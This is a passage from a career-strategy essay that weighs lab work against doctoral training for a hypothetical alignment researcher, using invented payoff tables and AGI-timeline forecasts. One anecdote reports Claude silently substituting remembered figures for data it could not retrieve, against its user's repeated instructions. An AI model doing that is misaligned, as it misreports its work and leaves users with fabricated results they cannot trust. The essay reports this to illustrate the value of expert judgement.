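Models may keep changing rapidly during a stall without becoming able to work alone, and each release makes part of what Marit knows about them outdated. If depth-first Marit joined the lab in 2032, five years behind, she might learn the current model within months and catch up on delegation within a year or two. Position-first Marit couldn't close a gap in research judgement nearly as quickly.

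A deliberate slowdown that also spaced out new models would preserve more of her familiarity. With the same invented 40% loss at each release, after two years she would still have 60% of what she knew if a new model came every two years, but less than 5% if one came every four months. If outsiders couldn't use those models, they would have no way to catch up before they were hired.

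## What technical depth would have earned

If Marit takes the lab job in early 2027, she gives up her place on the doctoral programme. How much she loses depends on what five years of training would have taught her, how much of it she could learn faster elsewhere, and whether anyone would still need it in the 2030s.

### How people build depth

The usual route to technical depth is a doctorate. A student spends about five years in one area, choosing questions, running experiments that mostly fail, and taking criticism from a supervisor and later from reviewers. The main alternative is a series of projects under a good mentor. Anthropic offers a fellowship that pairs people with mentors and pays them $3,850 a week, with about $15,000 a month for computing power. Anthropic looks for people who want to move into full-time safety research, but it doesn't promise them a job.

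The early stages of technical training can go quickly. Neel Nanda works at Google DeepMind on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025), he tells newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics, then move on to projects of one to five days. He also advises them to practise coming up with research ideas and to copy a mentor's research taste if they can.

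Taste takes longer to develop because the feedback is slow. A researcher knows within an hour whether a bug fix worked, but she may not find out for nine months that she picked a bad question. A five-year doctorate made up of nine-month projects would give her only six or seven chances to learn from that kind of mistake. A mentor can speed this up. Marit could rank five ideas, see which ones her supervisor would drop, and ask why, without spending nine months on each.

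Some people in the field think newcomers overestimate how many years this takes. A few researchers have done useful work within their first year, and several respected senior people have only a few years' experience. Doctoral students also produce research before they graduate. But most of the fast starters already had a background in machine learning, and the people who tried for a year without success are much less visible. It is also easier to contribute to somebody else's project than to know which project to start. Marit has two years of experiments behind her and can probably contribute to one already.

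AI agents might also shorten the process. If they cut a nine-month project to two months, she would see the results of many more projects, provided she took the time to work out why each one succeeded or failed.

### What depth is good for

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, once asked Claude to collect official data going back to before the pandemic. Claude couldn't get the figures from before 2019 and didn't say so. It filled the gap with numbers it remembered from training, although he had told it several times not to. McCrory thinks a person needs tacit knowledge to notice that such a result looks wrong and investigate it. He told the story on a podcast in June, which The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier* reproduces. An invented baseline in an alignment experiment could be just as hard to notice.

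Technical depth also helps people choose questions. On the same podcast, Jack Clark described a safety researcher giving nine Claude agents different areas to pursue. He said the agents could be very effective with those directions but tended to fall back on formulaic research without them. This fits the NeurIPS test, in which agents chose their approaches badly.

The rarest and potentially most valuable use of depth is starting a new line of research. Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners. Few doctorates lead to anything like that, but the benefit can be very large because other people take up the work.

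MATS's 2024 report on talent needs, based on 31 interviews with people in the field, describes Connectors as people who turn ideas about how AI might go wrong into research that others can carry out. Iterators are strong experimenters who push an existing line of work forward, and Amplifiers mainly manage and communicate. MATS found that Connectors were the hardest to train because they need long immersion in the subject.

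### How much depth is enough

Most work with AI agents may need much less than a doctorate. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the session's task on a five-point scale. A session counted as a verified success if it appeared to achieve the user's aim and left hard evidence, such as passing tests.

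Novices reached verified success 15% of the time, while people at intermediate level or above reached it 28 to 33% of the time. Anthropic concluded that the benefit of expertise comes "mostly from competence, not mastery". If research worked the same way, two or three years of training would give Marit most of what she needs to direct agents, and the last years of a doctorate would add little.

One weakness of the study is that Claude judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look like a novice. Anthropic reduced this problem by comparing sessions of the same kind, value and month, but didn't remove it. The sessions were also mostly coding or other practical work, where tests can show whether something succeeded. Mastery could easily be worth more on questions without tests, which people would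 probably keep working on themselves the longest in a stall.

### A payoff that may come too late

Technical depth takes years to become useful, and full automation might arrive first. Ord considers the same problem for writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect, including planning, publication and a year or more of readers. He gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within that time. If the book would be worthless after that but otherwise keep its full value, the deadline reduces its expected value by 20%. That loss is small when one project could easily do several times as much good as another.

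The same reasoning gives a threshold. If *p* is the chance that a slow project comes too late, it beats a quick one when

(value of the slow project) ÷ (value of the quick project) > 1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

With Ord's 20%, the slow project has to be worth 1.25 times as much as the quick one. Marit's doctorate would end around mid-2032. If the middle period's probability is again spread evenly, the milestone has about a 26% chance of coming before then with the broad weights and 54% with the short-leaning ones.

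Ord also points out that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, so the same work does more good if done early. He thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of being late. The last column below illustrates the effect if a piece of work is worth twice as much now as in 2032.

| Slow project | Chance it is too late | Value needed, relative to quick work | Needed if early work counts double |
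|---|---|---|---|
| Ord's book | 20% | 1.25 times | 2.5 times |
| Doctorate, broad weights | 26% | 1.4 times | 2.7 times |
| Doctorate, short-leaning weights | 54% | 2.2 times | 4.4 times |

A doctorate that made Marit twice as useful would therefore be worth it on the broad weights if early work had no special value, but it would fail every other test she is likely to apply. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce benefits, it is still the best option about half the time after accounting for timelines.

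Doubling may even be too low. Suppose the value of one more researcher is inversely proportional to the number already in the field. Joining a field of 300 people would then do five times as much good as joining one of 1,500. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. But most of them are at the start of their careers, so they will compete far more for the work Marit can do now than for the work she could do after a doctorate. As the field grows, technical depth will therefore lose less of its value than ordinary early-career work will.

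Ord's discount is also too small for a doctorate in one respect. A book does much of its good soon after it appears, whereas expertise is useful year by year, and automation could cut that short. On the broad weights, the chance that the milestone hasn't been reached falls from about 74% in mid-2032 to 50% in early 2038. Averaged over those years, Marit would keep about 62% of the value of her training, not 74%. On the short-leaning weights, she would keep a little under 40%. These figures leave out the research she does as a student, which would raise them, and anything she does after 2038.

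### Who was hiring for depth in 2026

Anthropic's hiring is some evidence of what technical depth is worth. Clark said the company was hiring more people with a lot of experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, and Claude now does much of that work.

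The headline is too strong, though. On the June podcast Clark described a "barbell", with more senior hires at one end and, at the other, people very early in their careers who are fluent with AI tools. Some teams were hiring slightly fewer young people, but Anthropic hadn't stopped hiring them. Clark also helps run the company that sells Claude, and the claim that Claude makes experts more valuable helps sales. His account of his own hiring is more convincing. He had planned to staff a new team on AI and the rule of law with engineers and legal scholars, then hired only the scholars because Claude could do enough of the engineering.

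McCrory's team has changed its hiring tests for the same reason. Economists applying to Anthropic once had to download data and run the analysis themselves. The team now puts more weight on whether applicants can direct a model in a messy situation and judge what it produces.

The formal requirements for alignment researchers are lower than all this suggests. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a job posting from early 2026, lists significant engineering experience, some experience of empirical AI research and some familiarity with safety research. Candidates don't need formal credentials, and published papers are only a bonus. A version from June, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), has the same criteria but a salary range of $350,000 to $500,000, up from $315,000 to $340,000. The wider range may mean Anthropic had become willing to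 pay much more for its strongest candidates, but the posting doesn't explain the change.

Marit doesn't need a doctorate to get in, and she already has an offer, so depth is more likely to affect what she does once she is there. *AI Safety Talent Needs in 2026*, MATS's summary of interviews with team leads and hiring managers, describes a growing field whose employers have become extremely selective. Labs still want Iterators, but they expect AI to take over much of that work within a few years. They increasingly look for people who also have a Connector's ideas, or who have exceptional research taste. These are impressions, not a count of hires, and managers can be wrong about what they will need in 2032. Still, Marit's current skill is running experiments well, and the people who hire for it expect it to lose value.

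### Resolution's bet on theory

Technical depth and automation can also support each other. Resolution, the non-profit that launched as Sequent, plans to spend heavily on automated research while building its strategy around theory. Its main founders are Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment.

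They believe theory makes more automation possible because it gives them a second way to reject bad results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents produce 1,000 ideas, of which 20 are good. An experiment passes 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones. That leaves 18 good ideas and 98 bad ones, and somebody has to look through all 116. If a theoretical check is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to the experiment's, about 16 good ideas and 10 bad ones pass both. The person now has 26 ideas to read, most of them good, and can keep up with many more agents.

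The calculation depends on the two checks failing independently. If a misleading idea passes both the experiment and the theory for the same reason, the second check adds little. Building a check that fails for different reasons takes people who understand the theory well enough to choose what to prove. Irving and his co-founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. They say people learn such things through long experience and close mentoring, and that current models are well behind the best human researchers.

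Resolution therefore wants experienced researchers and doesn't plan to take on people who still need a lot of mentoring. The founders admit that this could hurt younger researchers, and that a shortage of experienced people already makes it hard to spend the available money well. Marit might not qualify today, but if she put technical depth first, she could be the sort of person they want by 2032.

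Theorists who start an organisation built on theory will tend to think that theory matters, but Resolution has also attracted substantial funding. By August, it had raised $160 million from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, and had nearly 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. Its founders had initially aimed for $100–150 million.

Resolution's founders aren't confident that automated alignment research will work in time, even if the AI systems involved are honest, because mistakes in matters of taste are hard to catch. They also expect that labs may refuse to share their newest models with outsiders who don't have strong security. A researcher with great depth but no lab position might therefore have to work with older models. At Resolution, though, she would be free to publicise bad news about alignment, which the founders give as one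 reason for staying independent.

### When AI masters the specialism first

Even if full automation comes late, it could still come too early for Marit's specialism, as AI's progress in mathematics suggests. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of research-level problems, the best AI score was about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Frontier models have also settled open questions, for example by disproving Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart.

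A student who began a doctorate in autumn 2025 to get good at solving hard, clearly stated problems would have lost most of the advantage of that skill by the start of the second year, even without fully automated research.

Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects AI to start automating AI research as it has already automated mathematics, and to bring much faster progress within a year or two. He helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible and now leads the Alignment Research Center, which works on a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail. So he still considers alignment theory worth his time, even though he thinks AI has automated mathematics.

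The biggest risk to the depth-first plan is that AI acquires taste too. McCrory, whose own story shows the value of tacit knowledge, expects models will soon have better intuitions than people about how to do good economic research. He doesn't know when social science will be fully automated, and Clark says nobody can yet measure whether AI has real creativity. But Marit could finish in 2032 with excellent judgement and find that a model's is better.

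How much she would lose depends on which skills her training gave her. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI can do the hands-on work of her specialism by 2032, even though full automation is still some way off. If 80% of her training's value came from learning to do that work, her expected loss would be 40% of the training's value, on top of the discount for lateness. If only 30% did, and the rest came from learning to choose questions and judge answers, her expected loss would be 15%. She can partly control this loss through her choice of topic, whereas the lateness discount is the same for every doctorate.

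### Which kinds of depth look safer

The specialisms most exposed to automation are those where a computer can check the work, such as writing formal proofs, speeding up code or raising the score on a fixed test. A lab can generate almost unlimited practice problems in these areas and train a model on the results.

Skill at designing evaluations looks safer from automation. To tell whether a test of honesty measures honesty, a researcher has to notice what the test leaves out, and models don't have many labeled examples to learn this from. Judging whether an experiment answers its question is similar.

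Empirical research with open questions seems a better choice for Marit than the least checkable subjects. Experiments can prove her wrong often enough to teach her something, while choosing and interpreting them still takes judgement. If nobody can show that an argument about superintelligence is wrong, Marit will struggle to learn from her mistakes, just as AI will. She could spend five years on such questions without getting any better at them, and an employer would have trouble telling whether she had improved.

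Technical knowledge also stays useful longer if it doesn't depend on one kind of model. Detailed knowledge of how today's models work inside could be obsolete by 2035, but statistics, experimental design and the general theory of how systems learn would probably still be useful if the technology changed.

A new area offers a different advantage, because someone who joins a small, fast-growing field can become one of its most experienced people within a few years. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that his quick rise was mostly luck, because he had entered interpretability when it was tiny and exciting. But new areas disappear more often than old ones, so Marit would want to learn something there that she could use elsewhere.

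Knowing two connected areas also gives some protection. Resolution's founders expect their theories of learning to show which parts of training matter most, and their work on supervising powerful AI to show what to do with those parts. If AI mastered the mathematics in one area, a researcher who knew both would still understand what the answer was for. The doctoral place is worth more to Marit if the supervisor works this way and lets her choose her own questions early, and much less if she would spend five years improving one method on one benchmark.

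## Comparing the plans with numbers

Marit has rough probabilities for three periods and some idea of how long each of her assets would last. She can combine them using an exercise from *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, an old forum post for people entering the field. It has four steps:

1. Write down how likely AGI is to arrive in each of several years. (The post uses 2027, 2032 and 2042.)
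2. Write down the plan you would follow if you were certain of each year.
3. Estimate how much each plan would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe.
4. Weight those estimates by the probabilities, and follow the plan that comes out highest.

"Argmax" is a mathematical term for the option with the highest value, and "~" means "roughly". The post took half an hour to write, and its answer can only be as good as the guesses that go into it.

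### Marit's guesses

Each payoff in this table is the good Marit would do, on a scale from 0 to 10, if full automation arrived in that period. All nine numbers are invented, though the evidence on tenure, supervision and training gives some reason for each.

| Plan | Before early 2031 | Early 2031 to 2038 | After 2038, or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position-first | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Mixed | 7 | 7 | 6 |
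| Depth-first | 2 | 6 | 8 |

If automation arrives before early 2031, the position-first plan works as intended. Marit has been inside a lab for up to four years, probably hasn't left, and has a lot of AI labour to direct. On the mixed plan she has the same access, but has spent a day a week on something else while her colleagues competed for the few jobs directing many agents. She could easily lose more than a fifth of the benefit that way, so she gets 7. On the depth-first plan she is still a student and gets 2 for the research she does as one.

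In the middle period, the position-first plan gives Marit perhaps a 37% to 57% chance of still being at her first lab after five years, and most of what she knew about the early models is useless. Under the mixed plan, she is about as likely to have moved, but she has published work to show a new employer and is better at checking results. Under the depth-first plan, she finishes her training around 2032 and may have six years to use it or almost none.

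After 2038, position-first Marit has probably left her first lab, and years of steering agents haven't given her the judgement she would need in a stall. She still gets 3 for ordinary alignment work. For mixed Marit, a day a week over ten years adds up to two years of research, which is useful but isn't a doctorate. Depth-first Marit gets 8 rather than 10 because AI may have mastered her specialism and she may not get a senior job at a lab.

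### The sums

With the broad weights, taken from Ord's forecast, the totals are:

- Position-first: (0.20 × 10) + (0.30 × 6) + (0.50 × 3) = 5.3
- Mixed: (0.20 × 7) + (0.30 × 7) + (0.50 × 6) = 6.5
- Depth-first: (0.20 × 2) + (0.30 × 6) + (0.50 × 8) = 6.2

With the short-leaning weights, based on Greenblatt's, they are:

- Position-first: (0.50 × 10) + (0.19 × 6) + (0.31 × 3) = 7.1
- Mixed: (0.50 × 7) + (0.19 × 7) + (0.31 × 6) = 6.7
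- Depth-first: (0.50 × 2) + (0.19 × 6) + (0.31 × 8) = 4.6

So the mixed plan wins on the broad weights and the position-first plan wins on the short-leaning ones.

These sums use the whole table, but someone who followed the four steps literally might not, because step 3 can be read as estimating each plan's impact only in the timeline it suits best. On the broad weights, Marit would then compare 10 × 20% = 2 for position-first, 7 × 30% = 2.1 for mixed and 8 × 50% = 4 for depth-first, and depth-first would win easily. But this leaves out most of what she needs to know, which is what each plan achieves when its timeline turns out to be wrong.

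The post suggests blending plans mainly for people who are risk-averse about their impact. Under the broad weights, the mixed plan has the highest average, so Marit doesn't have to be risk-averse to prefer it.

The other sets of weights from the forecasts give these totals:

| Weights for the three periods | Position-first | Mixed | Depth-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad (20/30/50) | 5.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
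| Short-leaning (50/19/31) | 7.1 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Kokotajlo's distribution (50/28/22) | 7.3 | 6.8 | 4.4 |
| Short-leaning, with a 20% chance of a long slowdown (40/15/45) | 6.3 | 6.6 | 5.3 |

A one-in-five chance of a deliberate slowdown is enough to put the mixed plan ahead, even for someone who otherwise agrees with Greenblatt. The mixed plan is never more than about 0.6 behind the best plan, while position-first is 1.2 behind with the broad weights and depth-first is 2.9 behind with Kokotajlo's weights.

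### Where the answer changes

Marit can also work backwards and ask how likely early automation has to be for each plan to win. Let *p* be the chance that it comes before early 2031, and suppose the remaining probability always divides 3 to 5 between the later periods, as it does in Ord's forecast. The average payoff in the later periods is then 4.125 for position-first, 6.375 for mixed and 7.25 for depth-first. Position-first beats mixed when

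10*p* + 4.125(1 − *p*) > 7*p* + 6.375(1 − *p*)

which simplifies to *p* > 2.25 ÷ 5.25, or about 43%. The same calculation for mixed and depth-first gives about 15%. So position-first wins if the chance of early automation is above 43%, mixed wins between 15% and 43%, and depth-first wins below 15%.

The 43% threshold is more useful than the totals because Marit only has to decide whether her estimate is above or below it, without settling on one forecast. Ord's 20% is below it and Greenblatt's 50% is above it, so their disagreement matters for her choice.

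The thresholds depend on the payoffs, though, and small changes to some payoffs would reverse the result. On the broad weights, the mixed plan leads depth-first by only 0.3. That lead disappears if the mixed plan's late payoff falls from 6 to 5.4, or if depth-first's early payoff rises from 2 to 3.5.

Both changes are plausible. A weekly research day is easy to lose when a lab is busy, and if Marit kept only half of those days, a late payoff of 5 would be more realistic. One commenter on the post thinks people who choose doctorates badly underestimate what they could do on short timelines, especially in governance or public outreach. If that is true of Marit, a payoff of 2 is too low.

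Under the broad weights, position-first needs a larger change to match the mixed plan. Its late payoff would have to rise from 3 to 5.4. If a long timeline were certain to be a stall, when labs still need people to direct agents, a late payoff of 5 might be reasonable. But a stall would also help Marit under the mixed plan, since she would be at a lab then too.

Position-first's lead on the short-leaning weights is fragile, since raising the mixed plan's early payoff from 7 to 7.8 would be enough to reverse it. If the mixed plan's day a week reduced Marit's early impact by exactly a fifth, that payoff would be 8 and the mixed plan would win on both sets of weights.

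The mixed plan may also look good partly because its payoffs are so even. Somebody who divides her time might be worse at both halves of the job. If Marit takes one point off each of the mixed plan's payoffs, it doesn't win at any value of *p*. Position-first then beats the other remaining plan if the chance of early automation is above 28%.

These changes are all smaller than the likely error in the guesses, so Marit can't use the totals to choose a plan. But the method helps her find the guesses the answer depends on, such as how much a research day would set her back early on and whether she would really keep it. She can ask people at the lab about both.

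The post warns people not to adjust their probabilities to justify a plan they already like. I think adjusting the payoffs is more tempting, because Marit can compare her probabilities with published forecasts but has no published figures for her payoffs. She could write the payoffs down before calculating any totals, and ask someone who made the opposite choice to fill in the same table.

### Very early automation and replaceable people

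Another commenter put most of their probability on the next five years and objected that the exercise had only one date in that range. The post's author replied that people could choose other years. The objection also holds for Marit's table, which puts 2027 and 2030 in the same early period.

If full automation arrived in late 2027, Marit would have been at the lab for less than a year under the position-first plan, and the lab would be unlikely to give a newcomer many agents to direct at such an important moment. If a quarter of the early probability falls in 2027, and the position-first and mixed plans are each worth only 4 when automation comes that year, both now total 6.3 on the short-leaning weights.

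For someone who hasn't started yet, the position-first plan works best if automation takes two to four years, so it doesn't get steadily better as timelines get shorter. A senior researcher who has been at a lab since 2023 could reasonably assign it much higher payoffs for 2027.

According to the post, the estimates should also be of *marginal* impact, the difference a person makes compared with what would have happened without her. If Marit turns the job down, the lab will probably hire somebody nearly as good. The same is true of the doctoral place, but perhaps less so if she would bring an unusual question to it.

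Suppose she cuts the payoffs of both lab plans by the same percentage to allow for this, and leaves the payoff of depth-first unchanged. Depth-first becomes the best plan at a cut of about 5% on the broad weights and about 35% on the short-leaning weights. Nobody knows the right percentage for her, but it probably isn't zero, because labs receive many strong applications.

### Whether early timelines have more leverage

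The table gives position-first Marit 10 for early automation mostly because of the AI labour she would direct. People who favour working on short timelines say the same effort also does more good there because fewer people will have had time to work on the problem and the danger may be greater.

Forethought examines this argument by separating how much a person can lower the chance of an AI takeover from how good the future would be without one. The same reduction in risk does more good if it protects a better future.

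Two of the organisation's researchers compared futures by estimating four probabilities for each of 2027, 2035 and 2045 and multiplying the four together. The probabilities were the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power (fewer than 20 people controlling nearly everything), avoiding other catastrophes such as war or engineered pandemics, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding a serious failure in how those people reflect and cooperate. One researcher's figure for 2027 was 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21, and the same researcher's figure for 2035 was 0.27.

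One researcher estimated that a future in which automation begins in 2035 would be about 30% better than one in which it begins in 2027, and the other estimated about 50%. A sudden takeoff in 2027 would make it easier for a small group to seize power. The estimates fall again if automation begins in 2045, mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, are more likely to be in the lead by then.

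Someone who can reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point if automation comes in 2035 would therefore have to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points if automation comes in 2027 for the early work to be worth more. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately meet that condition, because on short timelines there is more money than people can usefully spend. Funders need time to build things up, so timelines closer to 2035 look better for them. Work on improving a future in which people have avoided a takeover, such as preventing coups, probably has the most leverage if automation is more than ten years away.

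It's unclear whether Marit is one of those experienced researchers. Her payoffs meet the condition on the position-first plan, where 10 is 67% more than 6, but not on the mixed plan, where both payoffs are 7. So whether short timelines give her more leverage depends partly on the plan she chooses.

She can multiply the columns of her table by these estimates. With one researcher's figures, the middle column counts about 1.3 times as much as the early one, and the late column about 0.7 times as much. With the other's, the middle column counts about 1.5 times as much, and the late column counts about as much as the early one. Either way, the mixed plan still wins on the broad weights, and the position-first plan still wins on the weights that lean toward short timelines.

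That is fortunate, because the estimates are very uncertain. The researchers say a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have put 2027 ahead.

### Crowding, and counting leverage twice

A more worrying possibility for the mixed plan is that the field becomes crowded. Forethought says that the effective altruism community, which has close ties to AI safety, has grown by 10–25% a year. Suppose the alignment field grows by 10% a year and, as in the doctorate calculation, one more researcher does half as much good in a field twice the size. If the three periods stand for automation in 2029, 2034 and 2042, the field will be 1.6 times as large in 2034 as in 2029, and 3.5 times as large in 2042.

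Marit would then divide her middle payoffs by 1.6 and her late ones by 3.5. With the broad weights, position-first and mixed both score about 3.6. At 25% growth, position-first scores 2.7 and mixed scores 2.3.

This is the best argument I can find for the position-first plan on long timelines. It probably goes too far, since most people joining the field won't compete for the work an experienced researcher does. A larger field can also make each researcher more useful by providing colleagues, tools and a clearer idea of the problem. But some discount for crowding seems right, and it makes the mixed plan's lead on the broad weights less secure than it looked.

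If Marit applies this discount, she should do it only once. Suppose she has divided her later payoffs as above, and the position-first and mixed plans are tied. She then reads that people should focus on short timelines because they can do the most there, and raises her estimate of the chance of early automation from 20% to 40%. Position-first now scores 5.2 and mixed 4.4. What she read was not evidence about when automation will arrive, so position-first leads only because she counted the same consideration twice.

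Advice often combines how likely a scenario is with how much good effort does in it, which makes it easy to count the probabilities twice. Greenblatt thinks most people should focus on short timelines, partly because he thinks they are likely and partly because he thinks effort does more good there. Marit can use his probabilities and her own payoffs. If she also gives short timelines extra weight because he recommends them, she counts his probabilities again.

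### Whether work for short timelines carries over

Greenblatt makes another argument, in his reply to Ord, that bears directly on the late payoff of 3. He expects work aimed at short timelines to transfer pretty well to longer ones without causing much harm there. He thinks work aimed at long timelines is less useful in practice if automation comes early.

The payoffs in Marit's table already differ slightly in this direction. Position-first keeps 30% of its best payoff when the timeline is long, while depth-first keeps 25% of its best payoff when the timeline is short. To match the mixed plan on the broad weights, position-first would have to keep 54% when the timeline is long.

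It might, if Greenblatt's claim is about careers as well as work. A good method for catching deceptive models in 2028 could still be useful in 2040, whoever developed it. But Marit's position-first assets are mostly her standing at one company and her familiarity with its current models, which don't last nearly as well as a published method. She could raise the late payoff by doing research that other people can build on, but then she would nearly be following the mixed plan.

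Forethought points out that direct work for short timelines builds a community of researchers who could move on to other problems if timelines turn out to be long. But it also thinks some long-timeline work needs an early start, so putting all of it off would have a downside.

### Whether it is easier to switch later

A related argument some people make is that Marit would have time to make a new plan if she planned for early automation and it didn't come, but not if she planned for late automation and it came early.

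The same reasoning applies to a whole community. Suppose 500 researchers think automation is equally likely to come in 2031 or 2041. If it hasn't come by 2031, all 500 will spend the next ten years preparing for 2041 anyway. So they could prepare only for the early date until 2031 and, if automation comes late, still spend more years preparing for 2041.

The table assumes that Marit follows the same plan whatever happens. Suppose instead that she follows the position-first plan but leaves the lab in 2031 to do a doctorate, which might raise her late payoff from 3 to 6. If her middle payoff stayed at 6, position-first would total 6.8 on the broad weights and beat the mixed plan's 6.5. But she would spend most of the middle period as a student, and if that lowered her middle payoff to 4, position-first would total 6.2 and fall below the mixed plan.

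The argument is weaker for anything that takes many years and must be done in a fixed order, such as a doctorate or building a research field, because nobody can do it quickly at the end. It may also be harder to give up a lab salary for a student's stipend at 35 than at 26.

Marit can also switch if she starts with the depth-first plan. She could leave the doctorate in 2028 if automation looked close, and raising her early payoff to just 3.5 would put that plan ahead on the broad weights. That depends on her noticing in time and on a lab still hiring people like her by then. Switching later is probably somewhat easier for people who begin with the lab job, but being able to switch improves every plan, so it gives position-first less of an advantage than the argument suggests.

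### Regret and the rest of the field

Toby Ord says it is a mistake to choose between plans like these by imagining how it would feel to get it wrong, as people often do (Wiblin 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*). People expect to feel like a "chump" if AI suddenly makes years of their work obsolete, but that feeling doesn't mean they made the wrong decision given what they knew.

In Marit's table, her regret in each period is the gap between her payoff and the best one available. Depth-first has the largest worst-case regret, 8, because if automation comes early she gets 2 when she could have had 10. The worst regret is 5 on the position-first plan and 3 on the mixed plan. If she only wanted to keep her worst regret as small as possible, she would choose the mixed plan whatever the probabilities were.

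On the broad weights, that plan would also have the highest expected impact. On the short-leaning weights, it would reduce her expected impact by about 0.4, or 5%, so she would lose little by choosing it to avoid regret. People with a rare opportunity can lose much more by avoiding regret. Ord's example is a project that takes five years and loses as much as half its expected value because AI might arrive first, but would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative. Someone who turned it down to avoid looking foolish would lose most of the impact they could have had.

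Feelings may still matter when two plans score nearly the same. A commenter on the forum post describes someone who would do eight times as much good on a long timeline but thinks a short one is seven times as likely. By these numbers she should work as if the timeline were long, but she would spend every day preparing for something she doesn't expect, which the commenter thinks could be counterproductive. If Marit has a strong view about which work she would do well, it should probably outweigh a lead as small as 0.3.

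Ord also thinks that individuals don't each have to prepare for every timeline. He wants governments and the safety community to make sure somebody is working on each plausible one. He thinks people who are well placed to achieve something now should continue, and people with a rare chance to build an institution or gain influence over a decade shouldn't give it up because AI might come first.

This removes one reason for the mixed plan. If Marit wanted to divide her time only so that she would be useful whatever happened, she could specialise and leave it to the field as a whole to cover the different outcomes. The mixed plan still has the highest average on her own estimates. On the broad weights that is reason enough to choose it, though it depends on a weekly research day giving her most of the judgement that full-time training would.

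Other people's choices also affect the payoffs. The forum post recommends asking what would happen if everybody followed its advice. If 100 researchers in Marit's position all use the short-leaning weights and choose position-first, each has a lower chance of getting a job directing large numbers of agents, because a lab has a limited number of them. Once the early payoff falls from 10 to about 9.2, the next researcher does better with the mixed plan, even though she has the same forecast as the others.

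One commenter points out that if everybody did a doctorate, the field would produce less research in the meantime, though the research might be better and attract more academics.

Nobody seems to have counted how many alignment researchers are preparing for each period. Ord thinks governments pay far too little attention to early automation, but he also thinks some of his colleagues and friends have become overconfident about it. If he is right about his colleagues, the people Marit knows are probably already concentrated on short timelines, and joining them is worth less than being one of the first.

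## Adjusting the plan and deciding when to change course

The mixed plan scores well only if Marit keeps the day a week it gives her, and she will lose that day at a busy lab unless somebody has agreed to protect it. A Google DeepMind engineer told Nolan (2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*) about working 60-hour weeks for a long time because the company needed to catch up. Marit will have the most bargaining power before she signs, so that is the time to get her manager's agreement in writing.

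### How to spend the day

One day a week is about 368 hours a year. This table shows one way to divide them, though the split is invented. Someone already at a lab can make the same choices, though the first might require an internal transfer.

| Choice | Hours a year | Cost if automation comes in 2029 | Saving if it comes in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join a team whose work needs hands-on research | 0 | Perhaps a later start at directing many agents | Builds judgement during ordinary work |
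| Work regularly without AI | 140 | Seven weeks of output | Keeps the ability to check results |
| Publish | 120 | Six weeks | Work that other employers can read |
| Learn one area well enough to referee it | 80 | Four weeks | A specialism that survives a change of lab |
| Keep contacts outside the company | 20 | One week | Job offers and a second opinion |
| Spread savings and reputation beyond one firm | 8 | Any gains on shares she sold | Money to retrain or take a pay cut |

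The choice of team matters most because it affects the other four days. A team that designs tests for new faults will give Marit more hands-on research than one that works to raise a known score. In the interview, she can ask what the newest member did last month and who reads the models' raw answers when a result looks odd. The risk of joining such a team is that the people who build the software for running agents will be the first to run thousands of them.

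Marit needn't give up AI to protect her judgement, since the trials of learning with AI found that people who kept thinking for themselves lost little. Before opening an agent's explanation of a strange result, she could write down her own. Once a quarter, she could diagnose a failed experiment without AI and record how long it took and whether she was right. These records would give her the baseline she now lacks, so she could notice if her judgement declined.

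Refereeing means deciding whether the evidence in someone else's paper supports its claim. It is good practice at telling fatal flaws from trivial ones, which the AI reviewer in the NeurIPS test couldn't do. It also gives faster feedback than running projects, because a conference reviewer can often read the other reviews of a paper within weeks. Refereeing five papers a year at eight hours each would take half the time listed in the table.

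Outside contacts are becoming more useful because some outsiders are gaining access to the labs. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Anthropic can withdraw that access, but while it lasts, a researcher could leave the company and still work on its newest models.

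### Publishing from inside a lab

Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules in 2025. Some papers now face a six-month embargo and need several approvals, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of a *Financial Times* report. The *Financial Times* spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The embargo covers strategically sensitive work on generative AI. Nolan adds that researchers found it harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in the company's products, as many alignment papers do. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

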